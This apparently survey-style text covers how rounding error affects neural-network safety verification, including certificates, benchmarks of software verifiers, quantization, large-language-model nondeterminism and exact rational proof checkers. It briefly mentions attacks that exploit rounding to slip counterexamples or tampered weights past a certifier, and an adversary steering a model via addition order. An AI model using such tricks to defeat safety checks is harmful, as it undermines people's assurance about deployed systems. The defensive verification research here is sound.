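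The last column uses a refinement that works before deployment. The developer runs the same network on x in 64-bit arithmetic and measures how far the 32-bit values are from the 64-bit ones. This distance plus the very small worst-case error of the 64-bit run is an upper bound on the 32-bit error at x. The 64-bit run also gives the actual sizes of the layer outputs, which are usually much smaller than the r_k imply.

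The share of inputs certified fell by 27.2 percentage points for CIFAR-10, far more than for the other datasets. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the term L_i ε grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the starting bound r_0 is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST ByClass. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST ByClass network has the same hidden layers and its share fell by only 1.16 points. Width has a smaller effect than input length. When Murray widened the HIGGS network's layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the drop in certified inputs rose from 0.42 to 5.93 points, and the 64-bit measurements recovered most of it.

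The certifier rejected every counterexample from the earlier attacks, and on the networks with altered weights it certified nothing at the standard radii. Allowing for rounding eliminated no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but the method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

On a laptop, the certifier took 5.5 to 192 seconds per network to bound the spectral norms. The same task took tens of hours in rational arithmetic for the CIFAR-10 network. Each input then took 2 to 8 milliseconds, or up to 16 with the 64-bit measurements.

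Murray compared these results with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that bounds each neuron in turn and widens the bounds to allow for rounding. ERAN's 32-bit mode verified 90.46% of MNIST images but at most 0.02% of the images in each of the other four sets. Murray then tried a more lenient version of ERAN, which does the analysis in 64-bit arithmetic and deliberately undercounts some 32-bit errors.

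| Test set | ERAN, no 32-bit rounding | ERAN, lenient 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 74.46 | 52.13 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 54.54 | 0.69 | 70.06 |

The lenient version took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. Murray attributes the lenient version's losses to where each method adds the allowance. ERAN adds one at every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the depth and width of the network, while Murray's certificate tracks one number per layer.

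The absolute scores are hard to compare. ERAN had an easier task, because its region is a smaller box inside Murray's ball, but the networks were trained with a method designed to produce good Lipschitz certificates, which favours Murray. The share that each tool loses to rounding is more informative, and ERAN loses a much larger share on four of the five image sets.

Sources also disagree about what ERAN's bounds cover. Murray classes ERAN as sound for floating-point execution, while Szász and colleagues describe the same family of methods as correctly bounding the full-precision value, which is a weaker guarantee. Murray's theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program that has no such proof.

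### Modelling the program itself

The allowance γ_n covers every combination of rounding errors, even the worst, though many of them never occur. A verifier can avoid allowing for those by modelling the program's operations bit by bit.

Such a model can be used to find rounding errors like one in SoftSign, an activation function defined as x / (|x| + 1). SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two 32-bit inputs for which the larger input produces the smaller result. At x = 15 the result is exactly 0.9375, but at x ≈ 15.00000286 it is about 0.93749994. The second denominator is just above 16, where the gaps between floating-point numbers double, so it rounds up by enough to make the quotient smaller.

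A software verifier can find this automatically. The user writes the function in C and adds the condition that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Many verifiers translate the program into a logical formula about the bits of its variables, and a solver searches for values that violate the condition. If the translation is faithful, a proof that no such values exist accounts exactly for the program's rounding.

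Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each program in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Tool | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
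| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. Only PeSCo produced false proofs, which are much worse for a safety argument than false alarms.

Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the programs containing a single layer with 2 to 10 values, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. Among the tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC gave the most correct answers. In one family of networks, which encode logic puzzles, it solved every problem with five input variables, where the largest network has about 320 parameters, but only four of the twelve problems with eight variables. In another family, 10 of the 16 problems it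 solved involved networks with layers only four neurons wide. The other 6 involved wider networks, and in each case ESBMC found a violation, which is easier than proving that none exists.

ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the programs but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

The project's researchers also translated ordinary networks from VNN-COMP into C and checked whether known violations, found by verifiers that assume real arithmetic, still occurred. The C versions reproduced the violations for 206 of 208 properties. This fits Murray's finding that rounding rarely changes the answer in 32-bit networks that nobody has tampered with.

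Mixed-integer programming, the method behind MIPVerify, can also account for rounding. FMIPVerify, a tool from 2024, does this by representing computed values as ranges of real numbers, so it bounds the effect of rounding instead of reproducing it exactly. According to Murray, its tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and its networks were about a tenth the size of Murray's. The smallest of Murray's networks has 216,000 parameters.

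Any approach of this kind also needs a solver whose own rounding does not produce false proofs. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, present JET, a solver that uses intervals with outward rounding on a graphics processor. They tried it on nine VNN-COMP problems whose networks have one hidden layer. JET correctly found counterexamples for two small problems and timed out on the other seven. The graphics-processor version of the verifier PyRAT wrongly reported both of those small properties as proved, as did α,β-CROWN on an ordinary processor after Tsao and Talbot switched off its usual search for counterexamples.

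One practical difficulty is that PyTorch, which PyRAT uses on graphics processors, gives no control over the direction of rounding. PyRAT rounds outward on ordinary processors, but switching the rounding direction is slow, and that version solved only one of the nine problems within five minutes. JET's intervals enclose the exact values of the real-number network, so JET prevents verifier rounding but does not by itself rule out deployment mismatch.

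### Changing the arithmetic

Developers often quantize a network before deployment, which means converting its weights and intermediate values to short fixed-point numbers or integers. This saves memory and computation and makes rounding easier to analyse.

Only products need rounding. With p digits after the binary point, cutting off a product's extra digits causes an error of less than 2^-p, so a sum of 784 products with p = 16 is off by at most 784 × 2^-16, or about 0.012. If the hardware keeps the full products and cuts off digits only after adding them, the error is below 2^-16, or about 0.000015. Integer addition is associative, so as long as nothing overflows, the order of the additions doesn't affect the result, which removes one of the main causes of deployment mismatch.

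Exact verification remains hard even when error bounds are easier to obtain. Proving a property of a ReLU network over the real numbers is NP-complete, meaning that a program can check a proposed counterexample quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verifying a quantized network bit by bit is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers generally believe that some of those problems are harder than any NP-complete one. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out tools that work well on particular networks.

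One such tool, from *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, expresses the exact behaviour of a quantized network as a mixed-integer program. Cutting off digits is awkward to encode because it is not a linear operation, but integer variables can describe it. To drop the last k binary digits of an integer a, the program uses integers q and r with a = 2^k q + r and 0 ≤ r < 2^k, and q is the result. On most of their benchmarks, this approach solved more problems than solvers that work on individual bits.

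Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) avoid bit-level verification in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*. They first prove that a controller stays safe even if its output is wrong by up to δ, then choose a fixed-point format whose error is guaranteed to stay below δ.

The introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a velocity v towards the wall, and p must never fall below zero. In exact arithmetic, it is safe to allow any v ≥ 0 with p − Tv ≥ 0. But at the wall the only permitted velocity is zero, so any positive error causes a crash. Braking earlier does not help, since repeated errors can still push the robot forward until it hits the wall. If the robot can also reverse, it can choose v so that p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, which leaves room for an error of up to δ in v.

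Teuber and colleagues treat this as a game. A player called Demon picks the control action, and an opponent called Angel picks the error and controls the environment. The control rules are robust if Demon can always keep the system safe. This check comes first because no network can be proved safe against rules that fail it. The condition for a network f is then that, for every p ≥ 0 and every error e between −δ and δ,

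p − T(f(p) + e) ≥ 0.

The error e is one more input, so an ordinary real-number verifier can check the condition. If the condition holds, each control cycle that starts with p ≥ 0 also ends with p ≥ 0, so the guarantee lasts for as long as the robot runs.

For a simple robot controller, the researchers proved safety with δ = 0.25. A 32-bit fixed-point version is far more accurate than necessary, with an error of at most 5.37 × 10^-6, and takes 68 clock cycles. Daisy, a tool that chooses a separate precision for each variable, produced a version that uses at most 17 bits per variable and takes 30 cycles.

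The realistic cases gained less speed. One was a cruise-control network with 256 ReLU neurons and more than 12,000 parameters. An earlier proof over the real numbers had relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, so the researchers first had to revise the control rules. Verification then took 9.3 minutes, up from about 2 minutes without the error term. Daisy needed 31 and 32 bits per variable to guarantee an error of at most 1.0 in the acceleration, and the program ran no faster than the plain 32-bit version. Needing so many bits for such a loose target suggests that Daisy's worst-case bounds are very conservative.

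When a network chooses between a few fixed actions, the smallest error can flip the choice where two scores are equal, so such flips can't be prevented everywhere. For a second cruise-control network, Teuber and colleagues instead proved that every action the network might choose with errors up to 0.01 is safe. They also verified two networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Those networks needed 42 bits when the same precision was used throughout.

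### Hardware and activation functions

Murray's certificate assumes that the hardware rounds each operation to the nearest floating-point number and supports subnormal numbers. Murray found that the machine-learning library TensorFlow instead replaces subnormal numbers with zero in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, with no supported way to turn this off. A variant of the certificate accounts for this by raising the absolute error allowed per operation from 2^-150 to 2^-126 in 32-bit arithmetic, which is still negligible. The Rocq proof does not cover this variant. It also assumes one fixed order of addition, although the underlying bound holds for all orders. The theory does not cover hardware-specific routines or low-precision accelerators.

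The certificate also requires activation functions that involve no rounding, such as ReLU, the absolute value and hard tanh, which cuts values off at −1 and 1. It does not cover the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh, because computing them introduces additional rounding errors. Murray expects that one more error term per layer would account for these errors.

Software verification can handle any activation function in principle, but the proof holds only if the compiled program does what its C source specifies. This may no longer be true if the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition. Manino and colleagues used C code of the kind that runs on microcontrollers, so their results do not apply to graphics processors. Functions such as the exponential come from a mathematical library, and the benchmark assumes that the library rounds them correctly, which IEEE 754 only recommends. For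 the 180 programs that call such functions, the researchers also tried giving the tools a library's source code. With one library, this removed nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka, but it gave ESBMC more code to analyse, and ESBMC solved fewer programs.

The fixed-point method of Teuber and colleagues assumes that the hardware cuts off extra digits and that no value overflows. They generated code for FPGAs, chips with configurable circuits, which let them choose the number of bits for each variable more freely than processors with fixed word lengths would. Their networks all used ReLU. Daisy works best on code without loops or branches, so they first had to unroll each network into a long list of single operations. The safety proof also depends on the model of the physical system, including the longest time between control decisions and the limit on braking.

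## Can rounding be bounded in large language models?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, which alternate matrix multiplications with attention, a step in which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens. They have billions of parameters and usually run in formats of 16 bits or fewer. Murray's certificate was tested on small image and data classifiers, and it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

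### The disagreement over enclosures

*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), a post by Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro on the forum LessWrong, proposes protecting society from powerful AI with software and hardware that come with safety proofs. One suggested project is a library that formally specifies all the popular machine-learning methods, with provable bounds on their behaviour. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would achieve this with nontrivial bounds, because graphics processors are nondeterministic and floating-point formats vary.

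Omohundro declined to bet but rejected the reason. A proof can avoid simulating the hardware by using an enclosure, a set (such as an interval) guaranteed to contain whatever the hardware computes. It then has to show that the enclosure does not overlap the unsafe region. As far as Omohundro knew, all the floating-point formats were precisely defined.

Another commenter replied that for a model like Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, running in 8-bit floating point, the intervals would become too wide to prove anything. The commenter said a useful argument would have to assume that rounding errors are effectively random. They found this assumption reasonable but thought the argument would rely heavily on it, since an adversary who controlled the order of additions could push the model into dangerous behaviour. Omohundro agreed that simple intervals can become very wide, and suggested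 splitting the input region, tracking correlations between variables and using AI theorem provers to find tighter bounds. The commenter expected the amount of computation to grow rapidly, because tracking every correlation takes exponential time.

The commenter also said that the blow-up seen in tiny models comes mostly from imperfections in the learned weights, not from rounding. Enclosures are useful for claims about many prompts. A single prompt doesn't need one, because the input is known exactly and a deterministic program can simply be run. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^51 prompts of ten tokens, so a verifier has to treat large groups of them together, and the intervals are already wide before any rounding.

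Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle, and that treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. The claim about size is well supported, but the claim about real numbers is too strong for small 32-bit networks, where Manino and colleagues reproduced 206 of 208 violations found with real arithmetic. Nobody has shown similar agreement for large models in 16-bit formats.

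Omohundro proposed avoiding the size problem by leaving the large model unverified and having it generate a program, a control policy or a simple network for the task, along with a proof that the result meets the safety requirements. Rounding inside the large model could spoil the controller or the proof, but a sound checker would reject a bad proof. The 12,000-parameter cruise-control network that Teuber and colleagues verified shows that this can work when there is a good model of the physical system. The commenter thought that requiring every potentially dangerous application to work this way would almost certainly be cripplingly uncompetitive. Hatfield-Dodds likewise expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software on some tasks, whose risks would remain. The small controller is therefore an option for some jobs, but it gives no guarantee about the large model when people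 use that model directly.

### Rounding in one long sum

The largest Llama 3 model represents each token by 16,384 numbers, so many of its sums have 16,384 products. If the machine rounds every step to bfloat16, the worst-case factor γ_n is

(1 + 2^-8)^16384 − 1 ≈ 5.5 × 10^27.

This overstates the danger, because Jeannerod and Rump proved in 2013 that with rounding to nearest, and without overflow or underflow, the simpler factor n × u is also valid for any order of addition. Here n × u is 64, so the error could still be up to 64 times the combined size of the products. Sums in bfloat16 can go badly wrong. If a program adds 1 to a running total 16,384 times, the total stops at 256, because 257 lies halfway between two bfloat16 numbers and rounds back down.

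Matrix hardware avoids most of this by keeping the running total in a longer format. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices on its graphics processors, can take 16-bit inputs, compute each product at full precision and add the products in 32 bits. With u = 2^-24, the worst-case factor is about 0.001. The program then usually rounds the total back to a short format, which in bfloat16 changes it by up to 0.4%. Both errors seem small for a single sum.

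The random-error assumption from the LessWrong debate has a mathematical version. Higham and Mary (2019) treat rounding errors as independent random numbers with an average of zero. Upward and downward errors then tend to cancel, and the bound grows with √n instead of n. Their factor is approximately

exp(λ√n u + n u²) − 1,

where λ sets the level of confidence. With λ = 6, the bound holds for a whole sum of this length with a probability of at least 99.9%.

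| Bound for 16,384 products | All steps in bfloat16 | Sum kept in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| γ_n | 5.5 × 10^27 | 0.00098 |
| n × u | 64 | 0.00098 |
| Random errors, λ = 6 | 25 | 0.000046 |

For the 32-bit sum, the random model tightens the bound about twentyfold, and asking for more confidence loosens it only a little. Raising λ to 10 gives a bound of 0.000076, and the chance that the error exceeds this bound in any of a trillion such sums is below one in 100,000. A model with 405 billion parameters needs roughly 25 million sums of this length per token, so a trillion sums cover about 40,000 tokens.

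These probabilities depend on the assumption that rounding errors are random, which they are not. In the sum of ones, every addition after the total reaches 256 loses exactly 1, so the errors all have the same sign. An attacker can also choose weights that give errors the same sign, as in Murray's altered networks. Even ordinary hardware can break the assumption. Fasi and colleagues (2021) found that tensor cores cut off extra digits when adding, which pushes results towards zero instead of letting the errors balance.

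Stochastic rounding is one way to make the assumption true. The machine rounds up or down at random and is more likely to pick the nearer number. Connolly, Higham and Mary (2021) proved that the √n behaviour then holds without assuming independent errors. An attacker who chooses the weights can't bias the errors without predicting the random bits. But the same prompt can give different outputs unless the machine reuses the random bits.

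The commenter on LessWrong also pointed to heuristic arguments, a line of research at the Alignment Research Center. Its *Research update* describes a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm that estimates the value of a mathematical expression, given a set of formal arguments. The idea is to presume that quantities are independent until an argument shows a connection. This approach might eventually apply to rounding errors across a whole network, but an estimate is a weaker guarantee than an enclosure.

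### How the bounds grow across layers

An error of 0.1% in one sum becomes a problem because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. Murray's recurrence multiplies the old error by a factor α_k at every layer. Over the 126 layers of the largest Llama 3 model, the bound on an initial error would grow by a factor of about 160,000 if every α_k were 1.1, and by a factor of about 10^38 if every α_k were 2.

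A worst-case proof has to assume that the error reaching each layer points in the direction that the layer stretches most. In a real network, an error stretched the most by one layer often emerges in a direction that the next layer stretches much less. A proof could use this by following directions through several layers at once, but that requires tracking correlations, which the commenter warned takes a lot of computation. The random model reduces the new errors at each layer, but it does not by itself stop a worst-case analysis from magnifying errors from earlier layers.

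Attention makes rounding error even harder to bound. It multiplies computed values by other computed values, so an error in one is multiplied by the other. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Transformers rescale their values before attention, which keeps them in a limited range where a finite constant can exist. A verifier would still have to establish both the range and the constant, and the constant may be large.

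### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A server usually groups requests from many users into a batch. The calculations run in small graphics-processor programs called kernels, and the batch size affects how a kernel divides up its sums. *Detent* (2026) describes several ways this happens. FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel, uses the batch to decide how many pieces to split its work into. When several processors combine their partial results, the software picks a method based on how much data they must send for the batch. Splitting a sum differently changes the order of addition, which can change the rounded total.

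A user's answer can therefore depend on what other people are asking at the same time. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this from run-to-run nondeterminism, in which the same batch gives varying results because parallel units add to a shared total in no fixed order. Modern language models rarely use such operations when generating text, so changes in the batch matter more.

Mixture-of-experts models can have another source of variation besides rounding. They send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that when experts have limited capacity, the choice of expert for one token can depend on the other requests in the batch. This could happen even in exact arithmetic, so a rounding bound would not cover it.

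Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in 2025. They sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, and had the program always choose the highest-scoring token. They got 80 different answers, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

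The difference here is harmless, but it shows how a tiny rounding error can change the text by deciding between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Every later token then depends on that choice. If an enclosure is too wide to determine which score is higher, a proof about the full answer has to cover both continuations, and each may contain more near-ties.

### The cost of determinism

A kernel is batch-invariant if the bits of its output for one request do not depend on the other requests in the batch. Estimates of how much batch-invariant kernels slow a model down vary widely. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh request that needed a deterministic answer forced the whole batch through slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) reports the added time for each type of operation,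 totalled over all of the model's layers. Batch-invariant kernels added between 8.61 and 19.16 milliseconds for each of four groups of matrix multiplications, and 13.97 milliseconds for attention.

Other reports of the overhead are much more favourable. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and text generation, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal. The company could not use NVIDIA's standard cuBLAS library, because it does not offer batch invariance. *CoRun* keeps most of the standard kernels and pads batches, since a request's place in a batch usually doesn't affect its result if the batch's shape stays the same. *Detent* fixes the information used to select kernels and, according to its full title, runs at near-stock speed. The high early overheads therefore seem to come largely from unoptimised kernels. *God Does Not Play Dice*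 makes batch invariance a condition for accepting kernels written by a language model.

Determinism guarantees identical outputs only if the model, the software and the type of processor all stay the same, as *DiFR* notes, and real services often mix several such setups. Within one setup, an auditor can rerun a prompt and check that the output is identical, and a verifier has only one function to reason about. But the worst-case bounds do not get tighter, because γ_n already allows for every order of addition. Determinism mainly helps methods that model the program bit by bit, which scale worst.

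### Modelling the matrix hardware

Bit-level methods also depend on how the hardware does arithmetic. The precisely defined formats that Omohundro points to specify which numbers exist, but not how a chip adds several products in one instruction. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) reports that matrix units for AI do not follow IEEE 754 and that their results differ between generations of graphics processors.

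Khattak and Mikaitis built software models of these units by experiment. They ran the hardware on inputs designed to reveal details such as the rounding method, wrote a model that matched the results, and compared the two on ten million random values. They repeated the process until every bit agreed. This is strong evidence that the models are accurate for ordinary use, but weaker evidence that they are reliable against an adversary. A unit that adds four products of 16-bit numbers to a 32-bit total has about 10^48 possible inputs. If a model were wrong on one input in a billion, ten million independent random tests would miss the mistake 99% of the time.

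*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* uses a theorem prover to choose the tests. It expresses possible hardware designs as logical formulas, and the prover searches for inputs on which two designs would give different outputs. Running such an input on the chip can then rule out one of the designs. The paper uses this method to build a formal model of three generations of tensor cores, which a verifier can use in proofs. Whether the model matches the physical chips still depends on the tests and on whether the right designs were considered.

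An enclosure needs less detail than this. If a manufacturer guaranteed a maximum error for each instruction, a verifier could use it without knowing the circuit. If the hardware cut off digits instead of rounding to nearest, the bound for a 32-bit sum of 16,384 products would roughly double, to about 0.002. Omohundro was therefore right that unusual hardware is no obstacle in principle, although the error limits must come from a source other than the definition of the format.

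### What has been proved for transformers

Verifiers have handled small transformers over the real numbers, where there is no rounding. In 2020, Shi and colleagues certified sentiment classifiers with up to three layers against small changes to the numbers representing one or two words, and later methods handle deeper ones. There appears to be no published safety proof that accounts for rounding in a transformer of any practical size. Murray's certificate covers only fully connected networks, which have no attention. The bit-level tools that Manino and colleagues tested are not limited to one kind of network, but the largest network in those tests had about 170,000 parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model has roughly two million times as many. For large language models, the proved results cover single sums and the formal models cover single matrix instructions, and nobody has yet combined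 them into a useful bound on a language model's output.

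## When are exact rational numbers the better choice?

Exact rational arithmetic prevents rounding errors in the verifier, but it is usually too slow for finding a proof. It works best for the last step, where a small program checks a result that a faster program has already found. Rationals suit this step because the checker can compute with them exactly and can always decide whether two of them are equal or which is larger. The network's parameters also convert to rationals without error, because every finite floating-point number is an integer times a power of two.

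### Adding inequalities to reach a contradiction

A program can easily check a counterexample to a safety claim by running the network on it, but showing that no counterexample exists takes more work. For linear inequalities, the evidence comes from Farkas' lemma, which says that if a finite set of them has no solution, we can multiply the inequalities by nonnegative numbers and add them to get something false, such as 0 ≤ −2. Conversely, if such multipliers exist, the set has no solution, because any solution would also have to satisfy the sum. If the coefficients are rational, the multipliers can be rational too.

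*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) used this lemma to make Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, produce certificates. Marabou solves linear problems with the simplex algorithm and can build the multipliers while the algorithm runs.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues use a small network as an example in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. Its hidden neurons are a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is y = 2b − a. The claim is that y is always below 4. To prove it, the verifier assumes y ≥ 4 and looks for a contradiction. ReLU is not linear, so the verifier considers two cases, one where b is inactive and equals 0, and one where b is active and equals x₂ − x₁.

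| Inequality | Multiplier, b inactive | Multiplier, b active |
|---|---|---|
| y − 2b + a ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −a ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −y ≤ −4 | 1 | 1 |
| b ≤ 0 (inactive case only) | 2 | – |
| b − x₂ + x₁ ≤ 0 (active case only) | – | 2 |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −x₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Weighted sum** | 0 ≤ −4 | 0 ≤ −2 |

Both sums are false, so y never reaches 4. The full certificate is a tree with one branch per case and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

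Each further split can double the number of branches, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that these proofs tend to be extremely large. The individual lists of multipliers can still be short. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that sparse certificates exist, with a limit that depends on the number of variables. A contradiction in d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers, and the active case above, which has five variables, uses six.

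### Repairing a solver's multipliers

A floating-point solver can propose multipliers quickly, but they are usually slightly wrong. Take the inequalities 3x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −1/2, which contradict each other. The multipliers 1/3 and 1 give 0 ≤ −1/6. If the solver returns 0.3333 instead of 1/3, the sum is

−0.0001x ≤ −0.1667,

which is true for x = 2000, so the contradiction has disappeared.

*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) describes several exact methods for checking a solver's decisions. One uses known bounds on the variables. If x is at most 1, then −0.0001x is at least −0.0001, and the inequality above is false again. This method fails if x has no upper bound, but in network verification the inputs and all the neurons are bounded.

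Another method uses continued fractions to find a nearby rational with a small denominator. The paper applies it to a solver's solution values. For the multiplier 0.3333, it would give 1/3. A third method keeps only the solver's choice of which constraints determine the answer, and solves those equations again in rational arithmetic. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) describes a fourth method, project-and-shift, which moves the approximate multipliers to the nearest point that satisfies the exact equations, then shifts them until none has the wrong sign.

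The checker multiplies and adds the inequalities itself, so its soundness doesn't depend on any of these repairs. A bad repair can make a valid proof fail the check, but it can't make a false one pass.

Floating-point numbers may also be able to provide this protection. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016), which introduced a certificate format for integer programs, suggests that directed rounding could allow valid certificates made entirely of floating-point numbers. These certificates would be smaller and faster to compute than exact ones.

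### The Imandra checker

Marabou's original certificate checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors or bugs could make it accept a false proof. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. They also proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a certificate, the verification problem it received has no solution.

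The proof follows the structure of the tree. At the end of each branch, Farkas' lemma shows that no solution exists. At each split, any solution to the larger problem must also solve one of the two smaller ones. The checker confirms that each ReLU split matches a ReLU neuron in the problem, since otherwise a forged tree could leave out part of the region.

The tests used two sets of problems, one about predicting collisions between two vehicles and one about robot navigation. The times are averages per problem.

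| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The researchers left out 50 proofs of 5 MB or more, and they turned off a Marabou optimisation that derives extra bounds from the ReLU constraints, because those bounds need their own proof rules.

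The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou, even though checking a proof is normally much faster than finding it, as the C++ times show. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to exact arithmetic and partly to storing the data in lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search. They did not measure these effects separately, so a better-engineered exact checker might be much faster.

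The soundness theorem starts from the equations and bounds that the checker receives, so it does not cover the program that translates the network into that form. If that program rounded a bound the wrong way, it could exclude a genuine counterexample before the checker started.

### How quickly exact numbers grow

Checking a certificate uses each number only a few times, so the numbers stay fairly short. Repeated squaring, however, roughly doubles a number's length each time. After ten squarings, the 24-bit significand of a 32-bit weight can reach 24 × 2^10 = 24,576 bits. Multiplying two numbers of that length by the schoolbook method takes about 147,000 multiplications of 64-bit words.

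The certifier that Murray later attacked had to deal with this problem. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes the certifier, which is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that proves programs correct. When a Dafny program runs, it represents real numbers as rationals of unlimited length. To get its Lipschitz constants, the certifier needs an upper bound on the spectral norm of each weight matrix.

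It uses Gram iteration, which starts from the weight matrix M₀ = M and repeatedly computes

M_(k+1) = M_kᵀ M_k.

Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easy to bound and never smaller than the spectral norm. After n steps, therefore,

‖M‖ ≤ ‖M_n‖_F^(1/2^n).

The diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has a spectral norm of 2. The bound is 2.236 at the start, 2.031 after one step and 2.001 after two. The Frobenius norm can be well above the spectral norm, but taking the 2^n-th root brings the ratio between them closer to 1 as n grows.

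Left alone, the entries would double in length at every step. Tobler and colleagues therefore divide each new matrix by an upper bound r on its Frobenius norm and cut every entry off after 16 decimal places. They bound the Frobenius norm of the matrix E of discarded digits and add it back:

‖M_k‖ ≤ √(r × (‖M_(k+1)‖ + ‖E‖)),

where M_(k+1) is now the shortened matrix. The numbers then stay about the same length, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

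Even with short numbers, rational arithmetic was slow for large matrices. Murray later ran the same iteration in 64-bit floating point with a bound on the rounding error.

| Network | Exact rationals | 64-bit with tracked error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17 min 2 s | 5.5 s |
| Fashion MNIST | about 20 min | 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 h 2 min 32 s | 19.5 s |

Murray's version computes the matrix product AᵀA and the sums of squares for the Frobenius norms in floating point, then increases those sums to cover their rounding error. The product's error in the Frobenius norm is at most γ_p‖A‖_F² plus a tiny allowance for underflow, where p is the number of products in each sum. For p = 512, γ_p is about 5.7 × 10^-14. The program keeps its running totals of the error in exact rationals, which is practical because that work grows with the square of the matrix width, while the work of computing the product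 grows with the cube. On the three image networks, the resulting bounds differ from the exact-rational ones by at most 3.5 parts in 10^11 per layer.

64-bit arithmetic accounts for most of the drop from hours to minutes, but other changes also contributed to the speedup. Tobler and colleagues used a 2021 laptop, and Murray used a newer one. Murray also computes AAᵀ instead of AᵀA where it is smaller, since both give the same norm. For the first CIFAR-10 layer, this means a 512-by-512 matrix instead of a 3,072-by-3,072 one, which Murray says cut the time from minutes to seconds.

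Tobler and colleagues' calculation is slower, but they have a proof about the code that actually runs, which Murray's Python program lacks. The slow part happens only once per network. After that, the Dafny program takes about 8 milliseconds to check each output. It certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, compared with 95.76% for an unverified program using the same approach, so it lost almost no certificates by using exact bounds.

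### Rounding in the right direction

Square roots, exponentials and logarithms of rationals are usually irrational, so an exact checker has to replace them with rational bounds. Each bound must be on the side that makes the claim harder to prove. For example, a certifier that compares the margin with L × ε can safely round the margin down and L up, but rounding either the other way could produce a false certificate.

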